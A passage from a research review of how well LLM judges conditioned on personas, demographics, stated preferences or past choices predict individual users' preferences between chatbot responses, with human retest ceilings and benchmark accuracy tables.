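If people repeat 80% of their choices, the ceiling is (1 + √0.60) / 2, or about 89%. This ceiling is higher than 80% because a retest compares two error-prone choices, while scoring a judge involves only one. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) draws the same distinction for correlations, noting that an ideal model without a human rater's noise can do better than a typical rater.

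Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) reports that simulations built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Dividing makes hard and easy questions more comparable, but scores can exceed 100%. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at r = 0.80, a judge that perfectly predicted their underlying preferences would correlate at 0.89 with their answers on one occasion, and so score 0.89 / 0.80, or 111%. Dividing also doesn't remove the effect of shared taste. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, and always predicting the majority answer is right 70% of the time, that strategy scores 70 / 80, or 88%.

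#### Where the assumptions fail

Error rates usually differ between items, so the formula overestimates the ceiling. Suppose people always repeat their choice on half of the pairs and toss a coin on the other half. Then r is 0.75 and the formula gives 85%, but no judge could expect to exceed 75%, because nobody can predict the coin tosses. As long as errors are independent and preferences stay fixed, the true ceiling is between r and the formula's value. For r = 0.80, the range is 80% to 89%.

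Errors in the two sessions may also be related, because people who remember their earlier answer may repeat a careless choice. This raises r and makes them look more reliable than they are. Lasting changes of mind lower r and make people look less reliable than they are. If 20% of preferences reversed between sessions and nobody made errors, r would again be 0.80, yet a judge could in principle predict every choice made in the first session.

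*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that estimates of the human ceiling vary substantially with the estimator used. It therefore credits a classifier with reaching a given share of the ceiling only if this holds under the most conservative estimate.

### How often people repeat their choices

Few researchers have asked people to compare the same AI responses twice. He et al. list the lack of a delayed retest as a limitation of their study. Kirk et al. report a human baseline (a mean τ of 0.57), but it compares the ratings and the ranking a participant gave in the same trial, so it does not measure stability over time.

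*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct evidence of how consistently people judge. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their response pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", so the error rate evidently varies with the strength of the preference.

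If r = 0.68 is accurate, the ceiling is 80%, or slightly lower if strong and weak preferences get separate ceilings. But r might have been higher in a forced choice, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer did not count as a repeat. The sample is also very small. Even if all 75 pairs were independent, r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.79, which would put the ceiling between 69% and 88%.

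*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger retest, using moral choices instead of AI responses. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. Participants went against their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

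These figures count departures from a person's usual answer, so they estimate e rather than 1 − r. They imply a ceiling of roughly 80% to 94%, which is probably a little too high because the researchers worked out each person's usual answer from the same choices. With six repetitions, even someone who tossed a coin would appear to depart from their usual answer only about a third of the time, rather than half.

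Keswani and colleagues also found that preferences drifted. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Prediction error rates were 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for stable ones. A judge's average accuracy may therefore partly reflect how consistent the people in a dataset are.

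Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 accidental retests in PRISM, where the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of them, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These figures cannot be used in the ceiling formula, because a rating can change substantially without changing which of two responses a person prefers.

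The researchers argue that many such ratings are non-attitudes, answers that people give without having an opinion. Others are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

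A person who picks A in 75% of contexts may simply have a weak preference for A, which a model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often true of constructed preferences, but not of non-attitudes, where there is nothing to learn. The distinction hardly affects the ceiling, since nobody can correctly predict that person's individual choices more than 75% of the time without knowing what in the context changes them. It does matter when researchers decide which items to keep. Removing greetings makes a test more meaningful, but removing every weak preference makes it easier and less like ordinary use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" verdict, so its accuracy figures apply only to strong preferences.

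A person's later verdict is sometimes better informed than their first. In a two-week study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that people's first assessments of AI outputs often differed from their assessments after acting on those outputs. Treating this difference as error would be a mistake, so the experimenter has to decide which verdict the judge should predict.

### Order effects and confidence intervals

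Judges are also inconsistent. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) used persona-conditioned judges to compare personalised models. In its main comparison, swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' verdicts in 14% to 30% of cases. In another comparison, paraphrasing one persona raised the reversal rate from 49.4% to 73.4%, so a judge's consistency can depend on how the persona is worded. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when simulating participants, favoured whichever model came first far more than the participants did.

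Shuffling the responses stops this bias from favouring one system, but the affected verdicts are still partly arbitrary. Running every pair in both orders is better. Suppose a judge picks the same response in both orders on 75 of 100 pairs and is right on 54 of those. Dropping the other 25 gives an accuracy of 72%, while counting each as half right gives 66.5%. Both figures are legitimate, but the 72% needs a note that it covers only three quarters of the pairs.

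Repeating the same prompt measures a judge's consistency, which is separate from its agreement with the person because a judge can repeat a wrong answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* ran each model ten times for each of 340 survey respondents. On a reliability scale where 1 means identical answers every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77.

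Confidence intervals should reflect how many people took part as well as how many pairs they contributed. One person's pairs resemble each other, and in PRISM four ratings produce six pairs. Suppose 100 people contribute 20 pairs each and a language-model judge is right 60% of the time. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the judge's successes have a correlation of 0.1 within each person, the margin is about 3.7 points.

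The usual solution is to bootstrap over people. The researcher draws 100 people at random from the 100, allowing repeats, keeps all their pairs, and recalculates the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two judges, the researcher calculates the difference between their accuracies in each sample, which cancels out much of the variation in how predictable people are.

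Chen and colleagues resampled participants in this way. Their gain of 0.13 points from written feedback had an interval of 0.02 to 0.24. It was the only one of 12 additions with an interval above zero, and the researchers did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons, so the gain may be due to chance.

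## Judging from demographics and stated preferences

In the simplest design, the persona contains only demographics or stated preferences. The judge needs no record of earlier choices, so the method can be used for someone who has only filled in a form. Experiments suggest that demographics help the judge a little at best. Stated preferences can be more informative, mainly when they concern something concrete, such as response length.

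### Accuracy with a demographic profile

Dong and colleagues tested this design in 2024 on PRISM and the three datasets they had turned into two-way questions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command R+, and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They call their strongest model GPT-4, but their appendix on model versions lists GPT-4o from May 2024. Each persona had eight to ten attributes, mostly demographic, though some personas included political views or personality scores.

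| Accuracy (%), guessing = 50 | Personal Reddit | PRISM | OpinionQA | Empathetic Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| Command R+ | 96.4 | 72.0 | 61.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.9 | 72.2 | 62.9 | 50.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 65.6 | 56.9 | 52.9 |
| No persona (probably GPT-4) | – | 68.5 | 57.5 | 49.8 |

The preprint and published version of Dong and colleagues' paper give the same accuracies. The last row comes from an appendix table whose caption names Command R+, but the caption is probably wrong because the table's with-persona figures exactly match GPT-4's.

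GPT-4 averaged 72.5% over the four datasets, which Dong and colleagues contrast with the agreement of over 80% that Zheng and colleagues had reported for ordinary judges. A high score on Personal Reddit raises GPT-4's average, which is 65.1% over the other three datasets.

The Personal Reddit score mostly reflects text matching, because one of the two posts often makes it obvious who the writer is. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the persona includes "I enjoy outdoor activities" and the judge chooses between "I love hiking" and "I prefer watching movies indoors". They liken the task to textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one text follows from another.

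PRISM was the only dataset on which the judge chose between chatbot responses, and GPT-4 was right 68.5% of the time without a persona. Adding the persona raised its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 on OpinionQA and 9.3 on Empathetic Conversations. The choice of model mattered more than the persona, since GPT-3.5 with a persona was less accurate on PRISM than GPT-4 without one.

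The 4.3-point gain is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and each PRISM figure, based on about 1,000 pairs, has a margin of error of almost three points. The difference should be somewhat more precise if the judge saw the same pairs both times. They also didn't test the judge with a stranger's persona, so some of the gain may come from having any persona in the prompt.

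Letting the judge declare a tie did not help much. On Empathetic Conversations, accuracy with three options was only 37.6% to 43.0%, compared with 33% for guessing, because the models rarely chose a tie even when it was correct.

### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the low accuracy to persona sparsity. Sparsity depends on the question as well as the persona. A profile that includes someone's political party may reveal a lot about their views on gun laws but nothing about which of two explanations of how to poach an egg they would prefer. Even a long profile can therefore be sparse. The personas for Empathetic Conversations contained ten facts about each writer, but different kinds of people wrote similar things about the same grim article.

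Adding relevant facts is the obvious remedy, but Dong and colleagues point out that it is hard to know in advance which facts will be relevant, and that collecting many facts from many people is often impractical and leaves gaps.

A judge may have low accuracy because the persona was sparse, because the judge failed to use the information it had, or because the person chose inconsistently. Human readers who saw the same OpinionQA profiles did about as well as GPT-4, which is consistent with the profiles being sparse, but the readers and GPT-4 could also have missed the same clues. A better test is to fit a statistical model that estimates how well the persona's attributes can predict the person's choices, and compare the judge's accuracy with that estimate.

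### How much demographics could reveal

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, had made this comparison a few months before their study with Dong. They took ten datasets in which several people rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that predicted a rating from the rater's attributes and accounted for some texts getting higher ratings than others from raters in general.

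The attributes accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. Differences between the texts accounted for much more, over 70% in one dataset. Neither explained the remaining variation, roughly 25% to 70%. How much personal attributes explain evidently depends heavily on the question. When Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on votes in the 2012 US presidential election, personal attributes accounted for 72% of the variation. That regression included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, but so did the one for the toxicity dataset that reached only 10.6%.

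A small share of variation can still be worth several points of pairwise accuracy. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and a member of the first prefers response A with probability p, while a member of the second does so with probability 1 − p. Group membership then explains a share R² of the variation in choices:

R² = (2p − 1)²

The best possible judge picks each group's favourite and is right with probability p, so

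accuracy = (1 + √R²) / 2

A judge that knows the group reaches 55% accuracy when R² is 0.01, 60% when it is 0.04, and 65% when it is 0.09, compared with 50% for a judge that does not know the group.

That is the most favourable case, because the population as a whole is evenly split. Suppose instead that 80% of women and 70% of men prefer A. Sex is related to preference, but A is still the best guess for everyone, so a judge is at best right 75% of the time whether or not it knows the person's sex. Demographics improve accuracy only when they change the verdict, which may be rare on PRISM, where one response is often better by general standards.

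#### What language models did with the attributes

Hu and Collier then put the attributes into the prompts of six models from 2023, using 600 ratings from each of four datasets. Averaged over the models, personas reduced the error on the three datasets with five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.22 points. But on two of those three, the predictions explained a slightly smaller share of the variation. This suggests that personas helped some models give ratings at about the right level but did not help them tell raters apart. That would not help a judge that only has to pick the better of two responses.

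GPT-4, the most accurate of the six models, did slightly worse with personas than without them on all three of these datasets. It improved only at detecting irony.

Personas helped most where people disagreed often but only slightly, for example when five raters gave a text 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The models could make a small adjustment for a particular rater, but they struggled when one person's rating was at the opposite end of the scale from the usual one, which is where a personalised system most needs help.

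To separate the model's ability from the quality of the persona, Hu and Collier chose 21 questions from the election survey that ranged from easy to hard to predict. They gave the models a longer and a shorter persona for each of 600 respondents. The more variation the attributes explained in the regression, the better the models predicted. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, captured 81% of the variation that the regression explained. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions often explained none of it. Most of the text-rating datasets are in that range.

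These results support the sparsity explanation. They also show that large models in 2023 could use strong demographic signals fairly well but often failed to use weak ones. A simple regression could use the weak signals, though it had the advantage of learning from real answers. Hu and Collier also suggest that models treat the members of a group as if they were all alike.

### Exaggerated group differences

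Later models treat groups as more uniform than they are. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, for which it used data from 63 countries. One of its baselines was a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real respondents with the same demographics.

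On the American questions, the lookup table and the best language-model result were both 58.9% accurate, while a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table reached 38.8%, while the models scored between 17.0% and 27.7%. Many of these questions have ten possible answers, but the models still scored below the table when near misses received partial credit.

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models. The baselines learned from thousands of real answers to the same questions, so they could predict common answers even without using demographics well. Such data doesn't exist for a chatbot response that nobody has rated yet. Still, the results provide no evidence that a capable model can infer an individual's views from a handful of demographic attributes.

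The study also measured how strongly demographics were related to answers. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they accounted for about 10% among real Americans and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. Across education levels, real people's views on whether the government should provide for everyone differed by less than five percentage points, while the models' answers differed by 74.

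Some of this exaggeration is unavoidable when a model has to give a single answer. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would answer yes. The most accurate guess is yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. But Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated about as much when it gave a probability for each answer, even though probabilities could have reflected the smaller gap. Demographics typically accounted for about 10 percentage points more of the variation in its answers than in those of real people.

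Larger models were no better, and Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. A persona-conditioned judge could therefore overturn a sensible general verdict because of a weak demographic clue. Writing the same profile attributes as a sentence instead of a list also changed about 9% of the two Claude models' predictions on the American questions, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was repeated.

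#### Personas that describe nobody in particular

A persona can also move a model's verdicts closer to people's without containing any information about those people. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (August 2026), Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues had six models judge how relevant documents were to search queries. They told the models to act as various assessors, such as a topic expert or someone who checks evidence, and deliberately left out demographics. They compared the verdicts with the human relevance labels that came with each test collection, so no persona was matched to an individual.

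Personas did not always improve agreement with these human labels. With personas, GPT-4o agreed better with the labels on only 13% to 26% of queries in the more open-ended of the two collections. The highest share in the study was 74%, for Qwen-2.5-72B on the other collection. Mohtadi and colleagues had chosen the personas behind that result because they were irrelevant to the query, and each listed professional skills from an unrelated field. An improvement over a prompt without a persona is therefore weak evidence that the model used the persona's information about a person.

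### Personal information in PRISM

Surveys and relevance labels give only indirect evidence of which chatbot responses people prefer. In a reanalysis of PRISM published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of personal information help predict what people reward. The reanalysis covers 29,347 opening-turn responses rated by 1,396 participants.

They measured 12 features of each response, including its length, its use of lists and headings, its similarity to the prompt, and phrases such as "as an AI" that often accompany a refusal. They then compared responses to the same message from the same participant, so differences in topic or in how generously people rate could not affect the results. Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, with the other features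 held constant. Similarity to the prompt was associated with ratings 3.7 points higher, lists and headings with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusal language with ratings 2.1 points lower.

The pooled baseline used these features and ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The table shows how much accuracy changed with each kind of personal information and, in the last row, with a more flexible pooled model.

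| Added to the pooled baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Reasons given for other choices | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Choices of people with similar priorities | −0.11 | −0.33 to 0.12 |
| Self-description in the person's own words | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.05 |
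| Feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Stated priorities, combined with how others perceived each model | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Wishes for an AI in the person's own words | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Taste for particular models, from the person's other ratings | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Written feedback on other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
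| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Demographics made predictions worse. A model can in principle ignore unhelpful attributes, but it has to learn which ones those are from limited data, and it will mistake some coincidences for patterns. If 60-year-olds in the training data happened to like lists, the model would wrongly predict that other 60-year-olds do too. The size of the loss is less certain than it appears in the table, where the figure also includes measures of people's experience with AI. In the test that the researchers planned in advance, demographics lowered accuracy by 0.32 points, with an interval from −0.68 to 0.04.

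People differed in stable ways. The average weight on length was 0.23, and weights varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses, other things being equal. Knowing who those people are would help a judge, but six conversations were not enough to identify them. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

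#### What carries over to language-model judges

This reanalysis used regressions and decision trees, and some of their limits do not apply to a language model. The twelve features cannot represent an opinion, a tone or the quality of an argument. A language model given the information that a participant is religious might detect that one response is dismissive of faith, which a regression on length and headings would miss.

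The free-text results transfer least to language-model judges. Chen and colleagues reduced each participant's wishes for an AI to a number that measures how similar the text is to a response. A short response does not resemble the instruction "keep it short", so this number cannot show whether a response follows the instruction. A language model can read the instruction itself, so the gain of 0.06 points is little evidence of what a judge could do with the same text.

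The findings about people apply better to language-model judges. In this dataset, demographics poorly predicted which of the measured features someone rewards, which would also be a problem for a judge that assumes older people want shorter responses. Most of what the statistical models could predict was general taste.

Dong and colleagues removed refusals and near-ties, which made their pairs easier, so GPT-4's 72.8% on PRISM is not directly comparable with the pooled model's 65.8%.

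The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether demographics help, since the profile raised GPT-4's accuracy by 4.3 points. GPT-4 may have found connections between profile and response that the 12 features missed. Alternatively, it may have had more room to improve, because the pooled model had learned general taste from PRISM ratings and GPT-4 had not. In that case, a persona might have prompted it to evaluate responses more like an ordinary user than an impartial judge. Running GPT-4 with other participants' profiles would help separate these explanations.

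### What people say and what they reward

Stated preferences seem more promising than demographics because they are at least about AI. If PRISM participants reported their priorities accurately in the survey, those who care a lot about safety should favor safe responses more than others do. Chen and colleagues found that whether they do depends on how one measures safety.

They found no such relationship on average when they used measures taken from the text, counting cautionary phrases for safety and numbers and names for factuality. These counts are poor stand-ins for what readers perceive. For example, participants did not see responses with more cautionary phrases as safer.

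They then used other participants' perceptions instead, averaging how factual, safe or creative those people had found the responses they chose from each of the 21 chatbots. Participants who placed a higher priority on a quality gave relatively higher ratings to chatbots that others perceived as strong on it. The average association was 0.85 rating points, compared with 0.00 for the text measures in the same analysis. It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality, so it was not just due to some chatbots being better overall.

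The likely explanation is that people state priorities in terms of abstract qualities, which they infer from concrete features that the survey never mentioned. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and responses with lists as more helpful. Someone who says that facts matter most may therefore reward length without ever having said anything about it. (Averages over many raters are also less noisy than a measure of a single response, which probably accounts for part of the difference.)

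Participants' explanations of their choices followed the same pattern. When participants said they had chosen a response for its creativity, they usually rated it as creative, but this reason was only weakly related to the features the researchers had measured. A judge given such explanations gets a fair account of how the response came across, but little information about why.

#### Requests about length

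Participants could also comment freely after each conversation, and some said the responses were too long or too short. Chen and colleagues searched these comments using word-based rules and found requests for shorter responses from 7% of participants and for longer responses from 24%.

The more often people asked for shorter responses in their other conversations, the less weight they gave to length. By extrapolation, a participant who asked for shorter responses in all their other conversations would be roughly indifferent to length, instead of giving 5.6 extra points for each standard deviation of length. Requests from earlier conversations alone showed a weaker but still clear association, so they could in principle help with prediction. People's relative priorities among the seven abstract qualities added no detectable information about the weight they gave to length.

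However, a request did not predict how much length mattered in the same conversation, which is puzzling if the request was a reaction to the responses there. The word rules were also crude, and an independent check suggested that they missed about four in five requests. Written feedback was informative about the people whose requests the rules detected, but there were few of them, so it improved overall accuracy by only 0.13 points.

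This implies that a sign-up form should ask about things a reader can see on the page. "Do you prefer short answers?" should help a judge more than "How important is helpfulness to you?" Chen and colleagues consider such direct questions promising but did not test them. The requests in PRISM came from people who had just read several responses and might have answered differently beforehand.

#### Creative writing and personal values

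For the creative-writing dataset LiteraryTaste (Chung et al., 2025), 60 readers described their reading preferences and then each chose one text from each of 100 pairs. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the stated preferences were also of limited use for modelling choices here. LiteraryTaste has far more evidence about each person than PRISM, so a shortage of choices is less likely to explain the result.

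Stated views may better predict other stated views. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) gave language models statements about one person's values and had them predict which other statements fit that person. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no examples and 63.5% with 200. None of the models did well in absolute terms, with averages between about 55% and 65%. Statements about happiness and ethics were easier to predict than statements about economics.

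The gain of 8.7 points is about twice what demographics added for GPT-4 on PRISM, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. It took 200 statements, far more than most people would enter into a settings page. Both the persona and the answer were also statements about values, so the model never had to predict how an abstract value affects someone's reaction to a particular text. The priorities in PRISM lost most of their usefulness at that step.

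### Would better descriptions help?

A defender of persona-conditioned judges could reply that these experiments used poor descriptions. On this view, researchers used age, education and a few slider ratings because those were the data available, and we wouldn't expect a friend to choose well from such a list either. Several of the researchers largely agree. Dong and colleagues recommend using judges only with personas that are as detailed as possible. Hu and Collier advise collecting attributes that are likely to predict the outcome. *When Synthetic Users Fail* limits its conclusions to demographic prompts and leaves open whether richer personas would change them.

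The best evidence for this reply comes from the 2026 experiments on Personalized RewardBench. Gemini-3-Flash was almost always right once it received the person's criteria for the question, so a capable judge can clearly apply a relevant description. But the benchmark's answers followed those same criteria, and a real user would rarely write out criteria for every question.

More detail about a user may not be relevant to the preference being predicted. The judge in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study had memories about the actual user, which are much more personal than a demographic profile, but it still did little better than always predicting the more common choice.

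## Judging from a person's past choices

A record of past choices is closer to what the judge has to predict than a demographic profile or a list of priorities, because each choice shows which response the person preferred. In most experiments with models from 2024 and 2025, such a record improved accuracy by a few percentage points. The gain depended heavily on how the researchers put the record into the prompt, and a single past choice sometimes made the judge less accurate.

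### Why choices are hard to learn from

Ryan and colleagues name two main difficulties. The first is data scarcity, because people in their benchmark often supply only 5 to 15 pairs for the judge to learn from. The second is preference attribution, because a choice does not show why the person made it.

Suppose the retired man from PRISM picks the three-sentence response about his town's shopping street over the longer one that argues for closing the street to cars. He may like short answers, dislike being lobbied, or want to keep driving to the shops. His choice helps predict what he will prefer in almost any later conversation if he likes short answers, but in hardly any if he just wants to keep driving.

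With so few choices, a judge can easily find a pattern that isn't there. A theory that has nothing to do with someone's taste, such as "prefers responses that mention a city", has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting all five choices. If a judge considers 30 such independent theories, there is a 61% chance that at least one fits perfectly.

### Three ways to put a history into a prompt

The simplest way to give the judge a person's past choices is to include them in the prompt as **raw examples**. In *EpiPersona*'s prompt, each example consists of an earlier conversation, two responses, and which one the user chose. The new conversation and its two responses follow. Raw examples keep all the detail but take up a lot of space, so the experimenter has to decide which ones to include. They can pick at random, retrieve the conversations most similar to the new one, or test which examples help.

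A judge can also be given a list of **extracted memories**. To imitate ChatGPT's memory feature, Ryan and colleagues had a language model write one to five insights about the user after each conversation, each a sentence or two long, and gave the judge the accumulated list. The extraction prompt included the conversation but no instruction to compare a chosen response with a rejected one, so the memories are more likely to record that someone enjoys cooking than that they dislike long recipes.

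An **inferred persona** is a paragraph about the person's tastes that a language model writes after reading their choices. It is short, and the person could read and correct it. But it leaves out most of the detail in the choices, and any wrong guess by the model becomes part of the description.

### How SynthesizeMe works

SynthesizeMe combines an inferred persona with raw examples, and it tries to check the model's guesses about a person before using them. Ryan and colleagues sorted each person's conversations chronologically, then used the oldest half for guessing, the next 20% for checking the guesses, and the most recent 30% for the final test.

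1. The model receives a pair from the oldest half and no information about the person. It speculates about what the person might like, explains which response they might prefer, and makes a prediction. The program discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong.
2. The program repeats this ten times with different random subsets of the choices. It keeps the set of explanations that best helps the judge predict the choices held out for checking.
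3. The model writes a persona from the remaining explanations and the choices they explain.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the program runs ten more trials with different sets of past choices as examples. It keeps the set that gives the highest accuracy on the held-out choices.

The final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. It is ordinary text, so it also works with models other than the one that wrote it. On PRISM, even prompts from the small Llama 3.2 3B improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

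The checks are weak when someone has made few choices, because a useless explanation still predicts the right response half the time. The median Arena user in the benchmark has seven pairs, which leaves one or two for checking. If ten sets of useless explanations each had an independent 25% chance of predicting two held-out pairs correctly, there would be a 94% chance that at least one set did so.

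#### What the personas contain

Ryan and colleagues tested whether personas match the people they describe. They gave GPT-4o-mini each persona with a PRISM participant's written account of what they wanted from an AI system, and asked whether the two were a strong match. For personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini said yes to 56.1% of the correct pairings and 46% to 47% of random ones. The personas evidently contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would fit a stranger nearly as well.

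Ryan and colleagues also printed the personas that ten models wrote for the same PRISM participant. Nearly all describe someone who likes helpful, clear and informative responses, which is true of most people. The personas conflict on response length, where people's preferences do vary. Llama 3.1 8B described a person who prefers usefulness to "elaborate or overly detailed responses", while Llama 3.3 70B described one who appreciates detail.

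Some of the text may not come from the participant's choices. An automated search had rewritten the instructions for step 3, keeping versions that produced useful personas for other PRISM participants. The version for Llama 3.3 70B includes an instruction to reflect the user's appreciation for contemporary approaches and their motivation to create positive change. Both phrases appear almost word for word in the persona that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for this participant, whose conversations were about subjects such as a kale salad, a football documentary and organised religion.

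### Results on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues tested these formats on PersonalRewardBench, which filters out pairs on which ordinary judges agree. This filtering keeps accuracy close to 50%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Information about the person | PRISM (%) | Chatbot Arena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Demographic profile | 53.9 | – |
| Extracted memories | 54.2 | 57.6 |
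| Inferred persona | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Selected examples | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| Inferred persona and selected examples | 57.0 | 62.0 |

The examples account for the whole improvement. On PRISM, an inferred persona was no more useful than a demographic profile, and adding it to the examples did not help on either dataset. Ryan and colleagues suggest that examples convey subtleties that the personas leave out.

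The reported 95% intervals, about ±1.2 points for PRISM and ±4 for Arena, are probably too narrow. An interval of ±1.2 points would require about 6,200 independent judgments, but the PRISM test set has 3,033 pairs, according to *EpiPersona*, which uses the same split. The Arena test set has only 284. The 3.4-point gain on PRISM is still probably real, but the gain on Arena is less certain.

Results were less consistent for smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the full method and the persona-writing instructions developed for the 70B model, which together raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM and from 53.7% to 61.6% on Arena. On PRISM, adding a person's history raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 51.7% to 52.2% at best, while a demographic profile raised it to 55.0%. Ryan and colleagues conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. This held for the trained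 models they tested at every size, but among prompted judges it held only for the two larger models.

#### Newer models

Ryan and colleagues also ran the full method on seven other models. *P-GenRM* adds a result for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Accuracy (%) | Arena, no history | Arena, SynthesizeMe | PRISM, no history | PRISM, SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4 | 61.8 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
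| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2 | 64.7 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.2 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1 | 66.4 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| o3 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 58.5 |

SynthesizeMe improved accuracy on PRISM for every model, but by no more than 2.8 points. On Arena, it lowered the accuracy of the two Gemini 2.5 models by 0.5 and 1.8 points. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained these models on the public Arena data, which would explain why they did so well without a history. The losses could also be due to chance, since each comes from a single run on a small test set.

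Stronger models did not gain more from the histories. The gain on PRISM was 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for o3, compared with 2.8 for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. No model in the table exceeded 59% on PRISM.

#### Do the gains hold up in other experiments?

*P-GenRM* compared SynthesizeMe with putting raw past choices in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy on PRISM was 54.0% without a history, 57.1% with raw choices and 58.2% with SynthesizeMe. With the 8B version, accuracy was 56.2% with raw choices and 54.7% with SynthesizeMe. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including past choices rather than from testing and selecting them.

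In the main comparison in *P-GenRM*, the best result on PRISM without training was 63.9%. It came from o3, using a prompt that has the model infer a persona for the current situation and then score each response by weighted criteria. The prompt also included the person's written wishes for an AI and their ratings of what had mattered in earlier choices. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement over SynthesizeMe came from the prompt's design and how much from this extra information.

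*EpiPersona* found smaller gains from past choices than Ryan and colleagues did. It used Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, as judges.

| Accuracy (%) | PRISM, GPT-OSS | PRISM, Llama | Arena, GPT-OSS | Arena, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 56.3 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| One similar past choice | 54.4 | 55.8 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| Three similar past choices | 56.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 63.1 |
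| Five similar past choices | 56.5 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| SynthesizeMe, persona by GPT-OSS | 57.2 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 64.4 |

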